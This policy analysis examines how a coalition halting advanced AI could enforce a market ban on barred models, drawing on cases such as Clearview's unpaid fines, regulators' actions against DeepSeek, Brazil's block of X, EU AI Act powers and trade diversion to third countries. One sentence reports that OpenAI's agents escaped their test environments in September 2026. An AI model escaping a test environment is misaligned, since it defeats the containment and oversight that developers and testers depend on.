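Customer checks are easiest when a company deals directly with the person using the model. A cloud company can ask business customers which models they intend to run and who owns them. It can't see the customers behind a reseller, and Anthropic's experience suggests that stricter identity checks make evasion harder but don't end it. They also make honest customers hand over sensitive documents. The coalition would probably achieve more by checking a few large hosts and resellers than by asking every chatbot user for a passport.

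Supplier declarations could cover much more of the supply chain at little cost. Each company would tell the next which models its product contained, and the AI bill of materials that the House committees propose would give these declarations a common format. But a mistake early in the chain affects every company after it. If three suppliers in a row each pass on the right information 90% of the time, the final customer gets it only 73% of the time. The 90% is invented, and it may be too high for companies that download unlabelled models.

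A declaration would have worked better against Anysphere than against the bank, because Anysphere knew where Composer 2 came from. The bank could have signed a false declaration while believing it was true.

Audits can uncover what declarations leave out, but they are slow and expensive. The House committees spent seven months investigating three companies, using document requests, briefings and internal evaluation records. They were also studying wider security risks, so an ordinary audit could be quicker, but no agency could examine every company that might have downloaded a model.

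The coalition could audit a small share of companies and fine offenders heavily. If a company saves $1 million a year by using a barred model, and auditors have a 2% chance of catching it each year, the fine must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Many small companies couldn't pay that. Raising the chance of catching it to 20% would reduce the necessary fine to $5 million. It therefore makes sense to audit large hosts and software makers often, and the rest mainly when there is evidence against them.

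Outsiders could supply some of that evidence. Fynn exposed Composer 2 a month before the committees opened their investigation. A coalition could pay rewards for such discoveries and protect the finders from lawsuits, since software licences often forbid reverse-engineering. Employees would be even more useful, because they may know about a barred model that no outside test can detect.

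## How can rules bind a provider with no local presence?

Audits and fines work against companies that a member state can reach, but the developer of a barred model may have no office in any member state. The coalition could still claim authority over it. For example, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour, wherever the company is based. But inspectors would have no local office to search, and courts in the developer's home country will rarely collect a fine for a foreign regulator.

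### Clearview's unpaid fines

The American company Clearview AI has copied billions of photos of faces from the internet, and police forces pay it to identify people. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it almost €100 million in total for breaking the GDPR. It had paid none of this by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Clearview was still ignoring the decisions, and there is no sign that it has paid since.

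Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver notice of a €20 million fine to Clearview, but nobody from the company came to receive it. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not begin collecting the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. One official said the regulator had never expected payment and chose the maximum fine to shame the company.

Clearview has fought its £7.5 million British fine in court instead of ignoring it. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard arguments in October 2026 about whether British privacy law covers the company. No decision was public by early December, more than four years after the regulator imposed the fine. American courts have had more success. In 2024 Clearview settled an Illinois privacy lawsuit on terms that lawyers valued at more than $50 million,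 according to *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* (TRT World).

A local office does not guarantee quick payment either. Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million because a court must confirm each fine first, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Unlike a provider with no local presence, though, these companies have Irish property and customers to lose if they ultimately refuse to pay.

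Clearview says it has no European customers, so Europe can't threaten its sales. A barred AI developer might have millions of customers in the coalition when the ban begins, but once it loses them, it is in much the same position as Clearview, and further fines will have little effect. To keep any influence over the developer, the coalition would need to offer it a way back into the market.

European officials have also tried to pressure people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and began investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping that Clearview's managers would face arrest if they travelled to Europe. A market ban could include similar penalties, though threatening foreign executives with prison might anger their governments more than the ban itself would.

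### DeepSeek in three countries

Regulators had more effect on DeepSeek because its users got the app from Apple and Google, two companies that do have local offices.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled personal data. On 29 January, a day before the authority issued any order, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek replied to the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it (Garante, 2025). The authority then used its power under Article 58 of the GDPR to bar the company from processing Italians' data.

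The company named in the order denied being subject to it, so the order's practical effect depended on the app stores. Italians who already had the app could reportedly still use it, and the website still worked. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the measure as still in force.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission persuaded DeepSeek, which had just appointed a local representative, to suspend new downloads of its app while the company worked on complying with the country's privacy law. Apple's and Google's Korean stores stopped offering the app on 15 February 2025. PBS notes that the suspension did not affect people who already had the app or used DeepSeek on a computer.

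In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. The company accepted some of the commission's recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean, according to Asiae's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

Berlin's data protection commissioner took a third approach. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. When DeepSeek did not comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025).

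Such a notice requires the stores to review the complaint, but not to remove the app. There is no public sign that either store removed it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes. A halt coalition would avoid this by giving the stores a list of barred apps and a legal duty to remove them.

None of the three actions stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights, nor were they meant to. South Korea got the best result, but it asked only for changes to privacy practices. DeepSeek seems much less likely to give up advanced training to get an app back into the Korean stores.

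### Brazil's block of X

Brazil forced a foreign company, the social network X, to comply with a court order after X had closed its local office. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of attacking Brazilian democracy. X refused. On 17 August it announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations, and said that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

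Brazilian law requires foreign companies that do business in the country to have a representative there. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new one, and when it didn't, he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August. The telecoms regulator passed the order on to about 20,000 internet providers. Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. Moraes also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps, but withdrew that demand within hours.

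X owed 18.35 million reais in fines and had left little money in Brazil. Moraes therefore froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider, on the ground that Elon Musk controlled both companies. On 13 September, banks transferred about 7.3 million reais from X's accounts and 11 million from Starlink's to the government. This was legally controversial because Starlink is part of SpaceX, which had other shareholders and was not accused of breaking the orders that led to the fines.

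The block also failed briefly. On 18 September many Brazilians could use X again because it had started routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which carries data for many websites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without also blocking unrelated sites. Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic, and Moraes fined X a further 10 million reais.

X soon complied by naming a representative, blocking the accounts and paying the remaining fines. Brazilians regained access on 8 October, after almost six weeks.

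Brazil had several advantages. X had about 20 million users there and was losing some of them to a competitor, Bluesky, which gained more than two million accounts in the first week or so of the block. Each user who left gave others a reason to leave, because people want a social network their friends use. Moraes could freeze Starlink's bank accounts, and the regulator could threaten its licence. X could also end the block quickly and cheaply, since Moraes had stated exactly what it had to do.

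Meeting the coalition's conditions could cost a barred AI developer far more than having a few accounts blocked. Its product also doesn't become less useful when other people stop using it. But some developers have affiliates with a lot of local property. In a middle-power coalition, Google's advertising business would be the obvious example. DeepSeek's owner, a Chinese hedge fund, would probably have much less local property to seize.

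### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Act requires a company from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the authorities' questions. It must resign if it believes the company is breaking the law.

The EU AI Act exempts free open-source models from the requirement to appoint a representative unless they pose systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 is below the Act's compute threshold for such risk, so it would probably be exempt. A representative also doesn't need to hold any of the developer's money, so the EU would have someone to contact but may have no assets to seize.

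On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict access to a model or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is about $10.5 billion. Alphabet could hardly refuse to pay while it did business in Europe, but a developer with no European business could refuse, as Clearview did.

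So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

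In September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission using that power or fining a model's developer under the AI Act. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

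A halt coalition could copy this system, but the Commission can't use it to bar a model merely because its developer is outside an agreement. The EU would have to amend the Act, for example by making the training limits a condition of sale.

### Where a ban can take hold

If a developer ignores an order, somebody in the coalition has to carry it out instead. The table compares the main candidates.

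| Who must act | Foreign apps | Foreign APIs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | stop new downloads and updates | no effect | almost no effect |
| Internet providers | block users who don't have a VPN | block direct connections, but not resellers | block download sites, but not existing copies |
| Payment firms | stop subscriptions, but not free use | stop direct payments | no effect on free downloads |
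| Cloud hosts | shut down services that run on their computers | remove models they offer to customers | remove public copies, but miss many private ones |
| Sites that distribute weights | no effect | no effect | stop new downloads from that site |
| Business customers | stop use at work | stop most open use | stop use by companies that fear an audit |

App stores are the easiest intermediaries to supervise, because Apple and Google run the main ones on most phones outside China. A middle-power coalition would have to ask Google to remove its own Gemini app. Google would probably comply, since it has a large business to protect in those countries, unless the US government pressed it to refuse.

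Internet providers can block both apps and APIs, but only if they know the addresses. The Cloudflare episode shows how a service can hide among others. A developer could hide its API the same way, by running it on a large foreign cloud that coalition companies also use for ordinary purposes.

Payment firms are especially useful for cutting a developer's income. In 2006 the United States required banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, a company in Gibraltar that earned most of its revenue from American players, shut them out at once, and in 2009 it agreed to pay $105 million to settle with American prosecutors. Competitors such as PokerStars stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors accused them of disguising players' payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery.

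Even an illegal trade can depend on a few banks. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the products. A coalition might find that resellers of barred AI also rely on a few banks, though some would switch to cryptocurrency.

Sites that distribute weights are the least reliable place to enforce a ban. If the coalition ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, users could look for it on a Chinese site or download it from one another. In 2023, Mistral published some of its models by posting a link to a file-sharing network, so nobody needed a central site to get them. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only if governments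 apply them in the right places.

### How much small obstacles reduce use

A determined user can get around most of these measures, but many people won't make the effort. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites.

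Studies of film and music piracy suggest that blocking works better when it covers many services at once. When British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to similar sites. In November 2014 the providers blocked 53 sites at once. Danaher, Smith and Telang found in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) that visits to those sites fell by 90% and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. Legal video services gained visitors. A coalition would likewise do better to block all barred chatbots on the same day, while permitted ones are available as replacements.

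People try harder to get around a block when they need the service for work. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, in *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (2024), looked in scientific preprints for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They estimated that scientists in countries without legal access, such as China and Russia, used ChatGPT somewhat more than scientists elsewhere. Their method identifies AI writing only indirectly, and scientists are unusually skilled users who often have to write in English. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocking keeps professionals out. Searches for VPNs also rose in Italy while ChatGPT was suspended there, which suggests that people tried to get around the block.

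The number of people who stop using a service can therefore be a misleading measure of success. In a hypothetical example, nine million casual users send ten requests a month each, and one million heavy users send 500 each. If a block deters 80% of the casual users and 20% of the heavy ones, the number of users falls by 74% but the number of requests falls by only 29%. If the developer charges by usage, its loss of revenue is closer to 29% than to 74%.

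### Consumers, companies and private copies

A ban could probably stop most casual consumer use of foreign apps, even if the developer had no local presence. App stores and internet providers could do most of the blocking, and payment firms could stop subscriptions. Some consumers would still seek out barred chatbots, but fining people for using VPNs would add little and would punish ordinary users for a rule aimed at developers. Many people also need VPNs for work or privacy.

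The coalition has the most power over business customers, because it can fine them instead of the developer. A bank or software maker in a member state has property, records and managers who don't want to break the law. Companies also provide much of the leading developers' income, so a rule on business use could remove a large part of it without the developers' cooperation. The rule would be weakest against small companies, which auditors would seldom visit, and against suppliers that hid which model they used.

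The coalition could do little about private copies of models. It could make new downloads less convenient, but it could not find existing copies without searching people's computers. The largest models' size would somewhat limit their use. Thirteen H100 chips, which would cost about $400,000, would have just enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model, although cheaper machines could run it slowly.

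Few individuals would pay that much, but many companies could. A group of thirteen chips would also be small enough to stay outside monitored facilities under MIRI's draft. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop, and a market ban would have almost no effect on people who already had those models.

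## Who would win the markets of countries outside the coalition?

A market ban does not apply in countries outside the coalition, so a developer that can no longer sell in Germany can still sell in Brazil, and it has a new reason to cut its prices there. Economists call this trade diversion. The developer recovers some of its lost income, and the barred systems spread to new users.

Bown and Crowley measured the effect for ordinary goods in *Trade Deflection and Trade Depression* (2007). When the United States put anti-dumping duties on a Japanese product, Japan's exports of that product to the average third country rose by 5% to 7%. The effect could be larger for AI. A manufacturer has to find distributors and ship its goods, but a developer can serve Brazilians from the same computers that used to serve Germans.

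### What a price cut recovers

Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens everywhere and earns $100 million a year, with $50 million from home, $30 million from the coalition and $20 million from third countries. As in the earlier example, a fifth of its coalition sales continue after a ban, so it loses $24 million. It then cuts its price in third countries by 35%, and use there doubles from 20 trillion to 40 trillion tokens.

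*New revenue in third countries = 40 million × $0.65 = $26 million*

The developer has recovered $6 million, a quarter of its loss. Its total revenue is down 18%, but the number of tokens it processes has fallen only 4%, from 100 trillion to 96 trillion, because most of the lost use has moved elsewhere.

The price cut raises third-country revenue only if use grows by more than 54%. If processing a million tokens costs $0.40, the developer's margin in those countries falls from $12 million to $10 million even though revenue rises. A company with idle chips might cut its price anyway because it has already paid for them, but a company short of chips, as Anthropic was in 2026, has better uses for them.

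American developers have more room to cut prices than Chinese ones. In February 2026, MiniMax charged $0.30 per million input tokens and Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*. DeepSeek's chatbot is already free. But demand doesn't depend only on price. DeepSeek's use kept growing after it raised its API prices in mid-August, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

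### Who supplies third countries now

No public source divides AI sales in third countries by supplier, so the evidence comes from counts of chatbot users, downloads and tokens.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share by country. The table adds figures for Iran, Syria and four African countries from a news report on LexisNexis.

| Country | DeepSeek's share, late 2025 |
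|---|---:|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda, Zimbabwe | 11–14% |

DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek was used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions, but other suppliers, probably mostly American, held at least 86% of the market in four African countries. Distribution through phones also helped DeepSeek. Its share was often high where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

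These estimates are a year old and leave out other Chinese models, including any built into local apps. They also rely on data from Microsoft's products, adjusted for differences between countries, a method that may work poorly where most people go online by phone.

Most potential customers have not yet chosen a supplier. In early 2026, 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 27.5% in the Global North, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). A developer that lost the coalition's market could therefore try to win new users as well as its rivals' customers.

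Chinese developers have a clear lead in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. In February, 70% of new derivative models were built on Chinese ones. The lead is smaller in broader counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which also counts image and other models, gives China 17.1% of downloads in one period.

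Download counts show where a model comes from but not where its users are, and automated systems may download the same small model many times.

Scientific papers give a better idea of where models are used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) looked at papers that relied on a single family of models. In 2026, an estimated 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The second group used non-Chinese open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Scientists are not typical customers, but these figures suggest that much of the Chinese lead in downloads comes from China.

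Chinese models are also ahead on OpenRouter, the American routing service. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The top nine models included six Chinese models, which processed 111 trillion tokens (53%), and three American models, which processed 19 trillion (9%). Models outside the top nine processed the remaining 38%.

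OpenRouter's figures don't include ChatGPT, the developers' own APIs or the big cloud companies, where American models are strongest. According to ITC.ua, OpenRouter's chief operating officer attributes much of the Chinese share to automated work at American companies, so the figures are also weak evidence about third countries. The figures count tokens rather than revenue, and Yicai notes that Chinese developers still struggle to turn their lead in traffic into income, while foreign competitors do well in the work that customers pay most for.

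American companies therefore probably still earn most of the money in third countries, outside a few states such as Russia and Cuba. But Chinese companies charge less and are growing faster.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

The American government is already competing for these markets. Its AI exports programme promotes packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications to foreign buyers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, from 78 applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. These groups get priority when they apply for export licences, and help with finding federal finance. They don't get contracts, so their selection isn't evidence that foreign buyers have bought the packages.

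Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Approving such deals would hardly change who supplies third countries.

Japan and South Korea have also agreed to help the United States promote American-style packages of hardware, models and software, and the Korean agreement mentions joint deals "across Asia and beyond", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Both countries are likely candidates for a middle-power coalition, which would require them to ban some of the products they have agreed to promote.

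China relies less on formal packages. Its developers release their models' weights for free, and Huawei works with African telecoms companies to distribute DeepSeek. Chinese lenders also finance the computers that AI runs on. In 2021, for example, Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei's help. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

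Washington may ask countries to choose between its AI initiatives and rival ones. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter said governments could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which revealed the letter, could not establish whether it had been sent. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

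### What a halted coalition could offer

A coalition that had stopped developing more powerful AI could not promise third countries the best models, but it could offer tested systems for particular jobs, such as translating local languages or reading X-rays. These can be cheap to train. At $3 an hour per H100 chip, the largest training run that MIRI's draft allows without approval would cost roughly $8,000, though collecting data and testing the result could cost far more. The coalition could pay for hundreds of such models and publish their weights, so that no government could later withdraw them. But no government can withdraw the existing Chinese open-weight models either, and each of those can do many jobs.

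Chips would be a more attractive offer. The coalition could exempt countries that accepted inspectors from the export limits in MIRI's draft, or rent them time on monitored chips in member states. It could also finance data centres on condition that they ran only permitted models, though it would then have to check what they ran.

Access to the coalition's market would matter most to countries that export software. India's IT companies earn most of their foreign income in the United States and Europe. If a US-led group barred software containing Chinese models, those companies would have to stop using such models in products for their main customers, whether or not India adopted the ban. Adopting it at home would then be less of a burden on India, and the coalition could offer easier market access in return. Ethiopia sells little software abroad, so the same offer would be worth much less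 to it.

Brookings proposes that middle powers buy AI together, on reciprocal terms, to give their own suppliers reliable customers. A coalition could let companies from third countries compete for such contracts if their governments adopted the ban.

Many governments would still hesitate, because they want several suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four ways for middle powers to gain more control: using AI from different countries, specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and sharing resources with other states. The argument for having several suppliers applies to poorer countries too. According to a Nigerian report described by Nairametrics, Nigeria could become permanently dependent on foreign AI. A Microsoft official quoted in the same article wants African governments to be free to choose between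 different kinds of model. That would also suit Microsoft, which sells access to many of them.

The coalition might achieve more by asking third countries for less than a full market ban. A third country could still allow any chatbot but agree not to host large training runs or let resellers send barred AI into the coalition. This wouldn't reduce developers' income in that country, but it would close a route around the ban and rule out a place that could become a refuge for forbidden research.

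### The three coalitions abroad

If middle powers formed the coalition alone, most third countries would already be buying from the companies it barred. A coalition with 20% of world GDP would leave third countries with about 37%, since the United States and China produce 43%. American and Chinese developers would compete for this market, and a price war between them would benefit users there but limit how much income either side could recover. The coalition would have little of its own to sell. Mistral's models accounted for only 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over twelve months, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

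Trade diversion would probably matter most with a US-led coalition. Chinese developers, shut out of rich markets, would look for customers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, as Huawei did. They would start with much lower prices. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than their competitors, according to an OpenRouter employee cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. American companies could at first compete by offering better models. But the halt would stop their progress, and on the earlier estimate Chinese models would overtake theirs after about seven months. American exporters would then be selling older systems at higher prices.

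The halt agreement itself could help Chinese developers win these markets sooner. If a US-led coalition cut off non-members' API access, as the notes to MIRI's draft agreement suggest, it would remove American competition and leave those markets to the Chinese developers the coalition was trying to weaken.

If the United States and China both joined, no large supplier would remain outside the coalition. In 2025 the United States released 59 notable models and China released 35, while no other country released more than eight, according to National Law Review. Third countries could keep using the American and Chinese models they had, if members still allowed exports, or run weights they had already downloaded. Smaller developers outside the coalition would have little to offer third countries at first. If those developers caught up after a couple of years, third countries would become their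 main market, so the coalition would have a couple of years to persuade third countries to adopt the ban.

### When outsiders limit their own exports

Governments outside the coalition could further some of its aims by restricting foreign access to their best AI. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did this for almost three weeks. A government that saw advanced AI as a source of military power might impose such limits for years. Developers would then earn less in third countries, and the most capable systems would spread more slowly.

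The effect of limiting AI exports depends on whether both superpowers do it, because limits by only one would mostly move customers to the other. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson 2026) reports concerns that the American limits helped Chinese suppliers. It also reports that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify were already using Chinese models to cut costs. China's draft export rules would not stop its companies from selling hosted services abroad, so for now they would do little to prevent this shift.

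Limits on chips could restrain diversion more reliably. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that might supply a lot of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. A US-led coalition could use similar rules to stop Chinese developers from renting the computing power they would need to serve millions of new customers abroad.

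The same rules could also annoy governments that the coalition hoped to win over, and push them towards Huawei's chips. The rules would do little to limit the use of open-weight models, because a company in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's computing capacity.
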